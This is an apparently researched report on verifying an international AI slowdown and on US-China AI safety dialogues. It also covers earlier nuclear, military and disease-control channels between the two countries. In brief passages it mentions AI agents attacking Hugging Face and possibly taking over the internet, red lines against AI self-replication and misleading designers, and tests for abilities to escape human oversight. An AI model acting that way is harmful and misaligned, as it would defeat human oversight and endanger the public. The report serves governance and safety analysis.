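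Money would shorten the research more than other parts of these lead times. Few people were working on the problems when Baker and colleagues surveyed them in early 2025, and more teams could work on separate problems at once. Several computer security experts told Baker's team that the situation was unfamiliar. Normally an expert can trust someone involved, but here the chip's designer, its manufacturer and its user might all be helping their government to cheat.

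Chip design cycles are harder to shorten. A company has to fit security features into its next design or wait for the following one, and one expert said it is hard to persuade chip makers to give up performance for security. Add-on devices avoid this delay. Once the new chips or devices are ready, someone still has to replace or equip the millions of chips already in use. Money can buy factory capacity for this. Putting a sensor on each server rack instead of each chip would require far fewer devices, but the errors would be larger.

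Red teams need something to attack, and repairs have to wait until an attack succeeds. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots and red teaming them before manufacturing at scale, partly because few organisations can carry out the most demanding attacks.

Getting both governments to accept the verification devices may take the longest. Each would need to confirm that a device in its data centres cannot spy or sabotage, by studying the design, scanning the devices, taking some apart and watching the factory. This can happen alongside the engineering, but only if both governments are involved early. For comparison, the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban met for twenty years.

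### A schedule from January 2027

Suppose a well-funded project begins in January 2027 to build add-on devices for existing AI servers, for use between the United States and China.

| Step | Dates | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design, prototype and test | January 2027 to December 2028 | Scher and Thiergart's upper limit of two years for one design |
| Red teaming and repairs | January to December 2029 | Assumed |
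| Manufacture and installation | January to December 2030 | Assumed |
| Vetting by both governments | January 2027 to December 2029, alongside the first two steps | Assumed |
| First use | January 2031 | Sum of the steps |

The schedule also assumes that both governments take part from the start and that the first design needs only minor repairs. If the second government waited until January 2030 and then took a year to vet the device, first use would move to January 2032. If the red team found a serious flaw, and engineers needed a year to redesign the device and six months to retest it, first use would move to mid-2032. Starting manufacture during red teaming could save several months but might produce unusable devices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, likewise estimates that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years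 if they made a serious effort.

Four years may be too long. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He called for AI companies to slow the development of more capable models.

The instruments would also become less effective as AI improves. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips in January 2027 would need about 120 by January 2031, and faster chips would reduce that number further. A system built to monitor large clusters would then miss it. This is less of a problem if the agreement covers only the most capable models at any given time, since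 the developers with the most chips will probably still be the ones building them.

### Could AI do the work faster?

AI systems can already do much of the programming, and Baker and colleagues thought they might make it cheaper to prove mathematically that software does what its designers intended. But speeding up one step doesn't speed up the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes this limit as Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a project takes T₀ months, and AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the new length is

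T = T₀ × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose half of the two years of design and testing, and a third of the year of red teaming, is desk work that AI does ten times as fast. That is 16 months out of 48, so f is one third and T is about 34 months. First use moves from January 2031 to October 2029. If AI did the same desk work instantly, first use would come in September 2029.

AI would not do much to speed up factory production, installation or talks between governments. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend." AI might not speed up review either. Anthropic found that when its staff began producing more code with AI, human code review became a bottleneck. Two governments inspecting each other's software would probably review it more slowly than a company reviews its own, and either might distrust code written by the other's AI models. Attackers can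 use AI too, so red teaming may need to be more thorough.

### Inspectors instead of instruments

Some advocates of a slowdown think governments do not need to wait for verification technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into the leading AI companies to read internal messages, work logs and code. Inspection has long been used in other fields. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

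Inspectors would see what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors with a narrower form of access might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets they had seen were out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that companies or governments would open their technology to inspection, and argues that even reliable detection would be useless because nobody could force a powerful government to comply.

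The objection to inspection supports using instruments, which could confirm compliance while revealing very little. The objection about enforcement applies to both inspection and instruments. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate problem, and suggest sanctions or ending one's own compliance as possible responses to a violation. These might deter a government that values the agreement, but probably not one that expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking it.

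AI companies and their employees have begun to ask for verification. In June, Anthropic promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would require, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It noted that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and wrote, "We don't have that long." In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

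In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called this "the key step for *verifiability*". The evaluators had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A willing company can therefore give outsiders access within about two months. But Anthropic invited evaluators it was prepared to trust, and admitting inspectors from a rival government would be much harder. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to admit inspectors.

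## Unofficial AI safety talks between Western and Chinese scientists

A hotline between Washington and Beijing will help only if the people at each end know whom to call and agree on what "AI incident" means. Since 2019, scientists, scholars and former officials from China and the West have met to work on problems like these. Diplomats use "Track II" for talks among non-officials, "Track 1.5" for talks that include both officials and non-officials, and "Track I" for talks between governments. The US and Chinese governments also began talking about AI during this period, so it is hard to tell how much the unofficial meetings contributed.

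### Brookings and Tsinghua, from 2019

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing held their first dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), a report from the Tsinghua side.

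The organisers and some participants already had government experience. Fu Ying, the Tsinghua centre's founding director, was a former vice foreign minister. John Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired general. Among the American participants, Ryan Hass had helped run an earlier state visit by President Xi Jinping while working in the White House, and R. David Edelman had spent years in a UN expert group on cybersecurity.

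The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' early 2024 account, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams worked quietly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to discuss the subject directly. By early 2024, the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

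Language was another problem. In Chinese, for example, a single term covers both AI safety (preventing harm by an AI system) and AI security (protecting the system from attack). The teams decided to write a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomy" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, which showed where the two governments differed, and did not negotiate shared ones. The teams have since released three reports on terminology.

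More than four years passed between the first meeting and the first six terms. That period included a pandemic, and the teams also had other subjects to discuss, so it is an upper limit on the serial time for this step.

### Scientists' meetings from Oxford to London

Computer scientists started the other main series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the meetings.

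The conveners shared a profession, and some had already worked together. In October 2023, the month of the first meeting, several of them published a joint paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Zhang, Bengio and Russell had also signed a public statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

Each of the first four meetings produced a joint statement:

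- **Near Oxford, October 2023.** The scientists asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its designers about whether it could do such things. Chinese industry representatives and policy experts also attended.
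- **Venice, September 2024.** They called for national AI safety authorities that would agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. The Berggruen Institute, which had helped to fund the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, was a partner.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They asked developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

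The series continued in London in April 2026.

IDAIS produced a list of red lines only five months after its first meeting. It could move this quickly partly because a statement by scientists commits no government to anything. But the conveners had also spent decades earning the reputations that persuaded the others to take part. A donor who started from nothing in 2023 could have rented a country house near Oxford, but might have struggled to get people of this standing to attend.

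### How many such dialogues exist

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of these meetings. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two, including IDAIS, focused on the safety and governance of the most capable models. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 dialogues on all subjects. Participants in the AI talks were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

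The number of dialogues appears to have risen to 12 by 2026, but this count doesn't measure how often they meet or how well they work. Some talks on other subjects now cover AI too. In October 2025, for example, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations adopted a written consensus that AI poses systemic risks no single country can address alone (NCUSCR, 2025).

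### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in 2023, but China had no equivalent, so foreign governments had difficulty finding a Chinese office to talk to. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes as China's self-declared counterpart to those institutes. In Chinese it is called a research network. Carnegie credits well-connected Chinese AI thinkers with building it.

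Chinese scientists and former officials who had spent years in unofficial talks helped to create CnAISDA, a body that foreign institutes could approach. Fu Ying presented it in Paris on a panel with Bengio, just before an AI summit. CnAISDA brings together existing organisations, which probably saved time.

The unofficial talks may not have been the main reason CnAISDA was founded. Other countries were setting up institutes, and China had an interest in being represented among them. In January 2025, a month before the launch, the Chinese company DeepSeek also drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI by releasing a reasoning model. Carnegie reports that since then China has promoted AI as a source of economic growth and begun to discuss its catastrophic risks more concretely.

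### What the governments did

The official record is short, and it follows the calendar of meetings between the two presidents.

| Leaders' meeting | On AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks | One meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | They agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No official AI talks for almost two years |
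| Busan, October 2025 | Xi mentioned good prospects for cooperation on AI | No official AI talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between governments | Talks in New York in September 2026 |
| Washington, September 2026 | They agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Next round due in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Another meeting due in Miami in mid-December |

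The Geneva meeting went badly. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the talks as a way to manage AI risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China saw them more as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, and its foreign policy experts wanted to discuss American limits on chip exports. Hass has called the meeting "shambolic" because nobody had done the diplomatic preparation.

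The two sides gave different accounts of what happened in Busan. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wrote that both had promised to continue cooperating on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI.

After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry briefly confirmed the agreement to hold talks on AI but gave no agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent used the New York meeting on 20 September to propose a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*,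 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to set up a channel.

The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for their AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This may be only a matter of style, but officials deciding whether an event is serious enough to report will need to know what the other side's terms cover.

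Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

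Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either side would check. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit.

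### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams kept meeting about twice a year during the 28 months when the governments held no AI talks. Because these unofficial talks continued at much the same pace, they cannot explain why official talks stopped in 2024 and restarted in 2026.

Summits explain the timing of the agreements better. Every agreement in the table came from a meeting between presidents, whose staff needed something for them to announce. Trade negotiators now also run the AI talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the first round had followed the logic of diplomacy and science, and that the trade teams took over because they already met often through a stable channel. People who had spent years in unofficial AI talks therefore had no obvious place in the new arrangement.

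Alarm over hacking, rather than summit politics, probably explains why the presidents chose AI. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the risks were growing, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to an early version in April because of its hacking ability. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, noted that a Chinese model had helped to contain it.

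According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators offered another explanation, that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed partnerships with 28 countries. This explanation suits Beijing and is hard to reconcile with the continuing American restrictions on chips, which suggest that Washington believes it is ahead and wants to stay there.

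The unofficial talks have a better claim to have influenced what the governments agreed. Three ideas appeared in them first, or seem to have done:

- **Human control of nuclear weapons.** The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had published this shared view by early 2024, and Biden and Xi adopted it that November. But the Pentagon had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so American officials did not need a think tank to suggest it. The dialogue may have helped by showing that Chinese experts would accept it.
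- **Red lines.** IDAIS published its list in March 2024. China's premier, Li Qiang, had already spoken in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross. The Chinese scientists may have influenced him, or they may have chosen a phrase that they knew their government liked.
- **An incident channel.** The scientists called for incident reporting in Venice in 2024, and Xiao proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents on the eve of the Beijing summit. Bessent proposed an alert system four months later. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and he could easily have had the same idea without reading either.

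The evidence on personal links to government is equally mixed. Former officials such as Hass and Fu know how to reach serving ones. On 10 November, Bessent spoke at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, whose dialogue had discussed AI a year earlier, but the speech shows access and doesn't establish influence. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says that the researchers in Track II dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI mostly work in separate professional circles. The Chinese side may have closer links. Concordia AI says that Chinese experts' published views help to shape the domestic debate, although they are not government policy.

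The unofficial talks probably did not cause the official ones, but they may have made some agreements easier to reach by testing in advance what the other side could accept. Even this is hard to prove, because one attraction of Track II talks is that governments can use an idea from them and deny where it came from.

Asking the people involved would not settle whether the unofficial talks helped, because any such poll would probably be small. Even if seven former US officials, picked at random, all said the talks had helped, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such officials who agree would run from 59% to 100%. People who give their time to these dialogues also have a reason to think them worthwhile, and former American officials cannot say what persuaded Beijing.

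### Interest instead of trust

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded at a UN conference, Edelman says mutual interest has sustained the dialogue even though the two governments do not trust each other on AI. Both countries worry that AI could set off a war that neither wants, and both fear what terrorists or criminals could do with it. He compares the talks to those between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

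If Edelman is right, the case for starting talks early looks weaker, because a government that suddenly needs to talk could become interested and simply begin. The trade negotiators did more or less that in September 2026, and got an incident channel within a week of proposing it.

The May 2024 talks in Geneva failed for lack of preparation. Both governments wanted to talk, but each had come to discuss something different. The new channel may have the same weakness, because the governments announced it without saying publicly what would trigger an alert. Experts could have worked out thresholds beforehand and tested them on imaginary incidents. Xiao was still proposing joint or parallel exercises of that kind in May 2026. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban went further and ran three worldwide trials, but they had a mandate from governments and national stations they could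 test.

Hass says that over seven years, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden progress. Funders who judged the dialogue by any single year might have closed it too soon.

Trust between individuals may matter more than trust between governments. Edelman discusses trust between governments, and the participants in these talks have never said how much they needed to trust one another. A scientist who admits in front of foreigners that a safety method does not work is relying on them not to embarrass her. Xiao, who has attended many such meetings, says experts on both sides have similar concerns regardless of politics.

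The official channel decayed much faster than the unofficial one. The governments did not hold a second meeting after Geneva, and a new American administration brought in officials with a different outlook. China's commerce ministry described the September 2026 talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, by contrast, has survived two changes of American president and periods of tension that led governments to suspend older channels. Foundations can keep paying for meetings when officials lose interest, but they cannot issue visas, and Xiao warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly.

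### Leaks and empty talk

Some critics fear that these meetings could leak sensitive information, and others that they accomplish nothing. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguishes two dangers from leaks. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems that are more useful for attack, or they might reveal how capable their country's systems already are, which a rival's armed forces would like to know.

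The think tank's answer is to choose subjects carefully. It considers these unlikely to cause either kind of leak:

- how companies carry out risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming, and what they have learned from doing so
- each country's experience of regulating AI
- which risks need international agreements, and where the red lines should be
- how an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe
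- safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving dangerously

IAPS is more selective about testing models. It thinks participants can share technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight, but for other dangerous abilities it suggests discussing how to govern the tests.

A list like this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since nobody can control what people say over dinner. But most participants in these dialogues are foreign policy experts who know few technical secrets, and much of the research is already public. Leaks are a bigger concern for meetings that include engineers from frontier developers, and Concordia AI found that such meetings are scarce. The list also excludes some of the most useful subjects, such as the details of chips and data centres, which experts would eventually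 have to discuss to design ways of verifying an agreement.

The criticism that these talks achieve nothing is harder to answer. No government has adopted the IDAIS red lines as law, and two years of unofficial meetings after Geneva did not get officials to resume their own talks. Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II inside and outside government. Edelman replies that officials rely on outsiders for the hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies they do not have time for. Unofficial experts can also explore a compromise without committing anyone to it.

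Edelman's reply would be stronger with an example of an official who used such a study. Without one, the best argument for the dialogues is that two meetings a year cost very little next to a satellite or a seismic network, so even a small chance of preventing a misunderstanding between nuclear powers could justify them. That argument fails if the meetings create false confidence. A shared statement signed by retired officials might lead a government to expect cooperation that the other side's serving officials never intended to offer.

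Critics also doubt that the scientists' concerns match those of the Chinese government. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese regulators still focus on controlling information and are unlikely to take up proposals about humans losing control of AI. It describes joint action against people who misuse AI in hacking, biology or chemistry as more promising. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but regulators may understand "human control" differently from the scientists at IDAIS.

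### How to run a dialogue

Several practical lessons follow from this history, and participants have suggested others.

Organisers should settle the agenda before anyone travels. Hass's main advice to the governments after Geneva was to align their expectations first. Comparing existing official definitions, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did, is a good early task because it produces something useful without concessions from either side.

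Xiao recommends holding the talks online or in third countries, and wants assurances that taking part will not cause researchers trouble when they travel later. Private foundations are suitable funders because they can keep supporting the talks through a political quarrel. To have the right mix of expertise, the talks now need more scientists and people from AI companies.

Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers specific subjects where both countries are at risk, starting with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. For emergencies, she suggests that each government first name contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later. She also asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.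 The presidents still met, so a dialogue between leaders can apparently survive such restrictions, though a technical meeting might not.

The hardest part of these talks is connecting the experts to someone who can act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that in both countries, expertise and authority sit in different agencies. In the United States, no single institution is responsible for testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with China about them. A Track II group that wants its work used would therefore have to maintain relationships with several agencies on each side and rebuild them whenever staff changed.

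## Channels that were built and then lapsed

A channel can lapse through staff turnover, which forces a Track II group to keep rebuilding its contacts. Governments can also forbid people to talk, or keep a channel on paper and ignore it. Funding meetings and finding successors prevents only the losses caused by turnover. It cannot make a government allow talks or make a general answer the telephone.

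A small addition to the stock equation separates these losses:

C = K × P × U

A channel's capacity on a given day depends on its working relationships, whether both governments allow contact, and how likely someone is to respond when the other side calls. Upkeep maintains the relationships, but however much anyone has spent on them, the channel can do nothing if either government forbids contact. American channels to China have broken in several ways, and much of the damage came from governments forbidding contact or calls going unanswered.

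### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces the laboratory's contacts with China to July 1978, when twelve Chinese scientists stopped there on a tour. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University, had been a research fellow in Copenhagen in 1964 with Ray Nix, a Los Alamos physicist, and the two had stayed in touch. Yang, who also had little-known links to China's weapons programme, became the main go-between.

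In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew brought home rock samples for his old colleagues to analyse, since the local rock affects estimates of a test's yield. Visitors' knowledge of the geology and depth of the Chinese tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association.

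The State Department approved a formal exchange in July 1994. Steering groups met in 1995, workshops to choose topics began in 1996, and joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, four years after the approval and twenty years after the first visit, the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how sensors, alarms and accounting software could protect a store of nuclear material. Four years is the better guide to how long the steps take when each must follow the last, although Hecker thinks the approval itself rested on more than a decade of earlier visits.

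Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. He says these controls weakened the direct ties to Chinese weapons scientists before any scandal. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) gives a more positive account. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, reports that 18 scientists from China's weapons academy travelled 28 hours to a 1997 workshop on export controls. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex. But the Chinese institute that had run the nuclear tests refused to join a study of seismic signals from mine blasts because it feared revealing the yields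 of past tests.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an American submarine warhead. The committee sent its classified report to the president on 3 January 1999, and a public version came out on 25 May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

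The *New York Times* had by then reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

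It is unclear whether the exchange leaked anything. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained warhead information by spying, which had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, since they might help with safety and nonproliferation. According to *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, elaborate controls governed what the scientists could discuss from the start.

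Hecker helped create the exchange and has reason to defend it, but part of his account supports its critics. He believes the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories organise research, and that such knowledge lasts much longer than any single secret. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. It could have learned much of this from the many Chinese scientists who trained at American universities and went home.

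The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex, along with early discussions of weapon safety and test-ban verification. China lost less because its weapons academy had been working with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and Hecker says it still does.

In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, who had been his host at the weapons academy in 1994, and Hu wanted to resume the exchange. But the general in charge of China's weapons research insisted that a senior American official first state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but, despite several attempts in 2005 and 2006, could not get it to accept "beneficial". Hu explained that the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons pioneers, because even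 their friends and relatives came to believe that they had relied on stolen designs.

The Obama administration did not write the letter either. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the exchange with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The weapons laboratories have still not resumed their exchange after 27 years.

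Civilian cooperation recovered faster. American and Chinese nuclear regulators had never stopped working together, and in May 2005 the American laboratories held another technology demonstration at the civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. Having several channels under different agencies helped because, after the Cox Report permanently closed the most sensitive one, the others continued some of its work. Hecker cannot tell, though, how much of the improved security reached the weapons sites.

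### Talks suspended over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues, as Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalled in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. The climate negotiators had not caused the break and could not have prevented it.

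Restoration began 15 months later, when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. They pledged to reinstate talks on defence policy, consultations on safety at sea and telephone links between operational commanders, and announced new climate work. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing withholds military contact to show displeasure, then offers to resume it as a concession. The United States may therefore have given something up to get back what it already had. A government that shows how much it values a channel may also give the other side more reason to suspend it.

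Kimmel names two earlier crises that caused a major pullback. One followed NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the other followed a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001. Three breaks in the 24 years from 1999 to 2022 amount to a chance of about one in eight each year. At that rate, the chance of five years without a break is

(7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.51

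A five-year grant for a dialogue that needs both governments' approval therefore has about an even chance of running into a suspension. The risk may be higher, since Kimmel lists only the best-known breaks, and Huang and colleagues describe a long history of military talks stopping and restarting.

It is hard to say how much harm the 2022 suspension did. Warships and aircraft from the two countries often operate close together in the western Pacific, and for 15 months their commanders had fewer ways to discuss a near miss. But Huang and colleagues think the restored channels remove only a small part of the danger. Telephone calls can help prevent an accident but do little about deliberate escalation.

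### The telephone that nobody answered

The American and Chinese defence ministries set up the Defense Telephone Link in 2008 for use in a crisis. In February 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart over the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The telephone line between the two governments had existed for 15 years, but the Chinese side did not answer it in the crisis. More spending on the equipment would not have helped. Regular test calls might have shown in advance that the Chinese side was unlikely to answer, but could not have changed a decision to stay silent. If Beijing uses silence to show displeasure, the line is least reliable in the crises for which the two governments built it.

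Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if an incident were politically sensitive. The new channel for AI incidents might avoid this if the agreement covers events that embarrass neither government, such as a criminal attack on both countries. Officials could then get used to answering before a politically sensitive incident occurs.

### The disease-control office in Beijing

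The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took even longer than the weapons laboratories to build its presence in China. Chinese and US influenza experts first discussed monitoring the virus there in 1978 and signed agreements in 1989, according to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*. The CDC's *The China Field Epidemiology Training Program* describes how China began training outbreak investigators in October 2001, with help from a senior epidemiologist sent by the CDC. The agency opened its Beijing office in 2003, 25 years after the first discussion. Much of that time was probably not spent on steps that had to happen one after another, since the 11 years between the discussion and the agreements produced no joint programme.

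The US CDC's office in China shrank far faster than it had grown. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reported in March 2020 that the staff had fallen from about 47 to 14 since January 2017. Greenberg's (2020) *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* gives CDC figures of 47 in March 2019 and 14 that December. FactCheck.org's *Biden Exaggerates CDC Cuts in China* cites 44 for March 2017. If the CDC figures are right, the office lost 70% of its staff in nine months of 2019. The group that dealt with new infectious diseases went from four Americans and ten Chinese to five Chinese.

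Part of the cause was a lapse in funding. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to help countries detect epidemics, and the money ran out in 2019. In January 2018 the head of the agency's global health centre told staff that the programme would shrink to ten countries, not including China. About 200 health organisations asked the administration to keep funding the programme.

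Politics also played a part. An American official told Reuters that the White House had pushed agencies to stop funding their programmes in China because it saw the relationship as one-sided. When Ambassador Terry Branstad defended the American presence, an administration official told him to "get with the program". The National Science Foundation and the American aid agency also closed their Beijing offices. A donor could have replaced the Ebola money, but could not have stationed American officials in Beijing against the White House's wishes.

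Most of those who lost their jobs were Chinese. One person who knew the office told Reuters that local employees tended to stay longer than the Americans and had the deepest knowledge. The CDC also ended the post of Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease agency. She left when she learned that her job would end in September 2019, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*.

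It is uncertain whether a full office would have detected COVID-19 earlier. A doctor in Wuhan first warned colleagues on 30 December, and the Chinese government declared an emergency on 20 January, so better information could have gained a few weeks at most. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Greenberg that more Americans in the office might have helped. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that the problem was Chinese censorship. The CDC denied that the cuts had hampered its response. An adviser like Quick might have heard rumours from colleagues, but they would have taken a risk by talking to her, because local officials were accusing doctors of spreading rumours.

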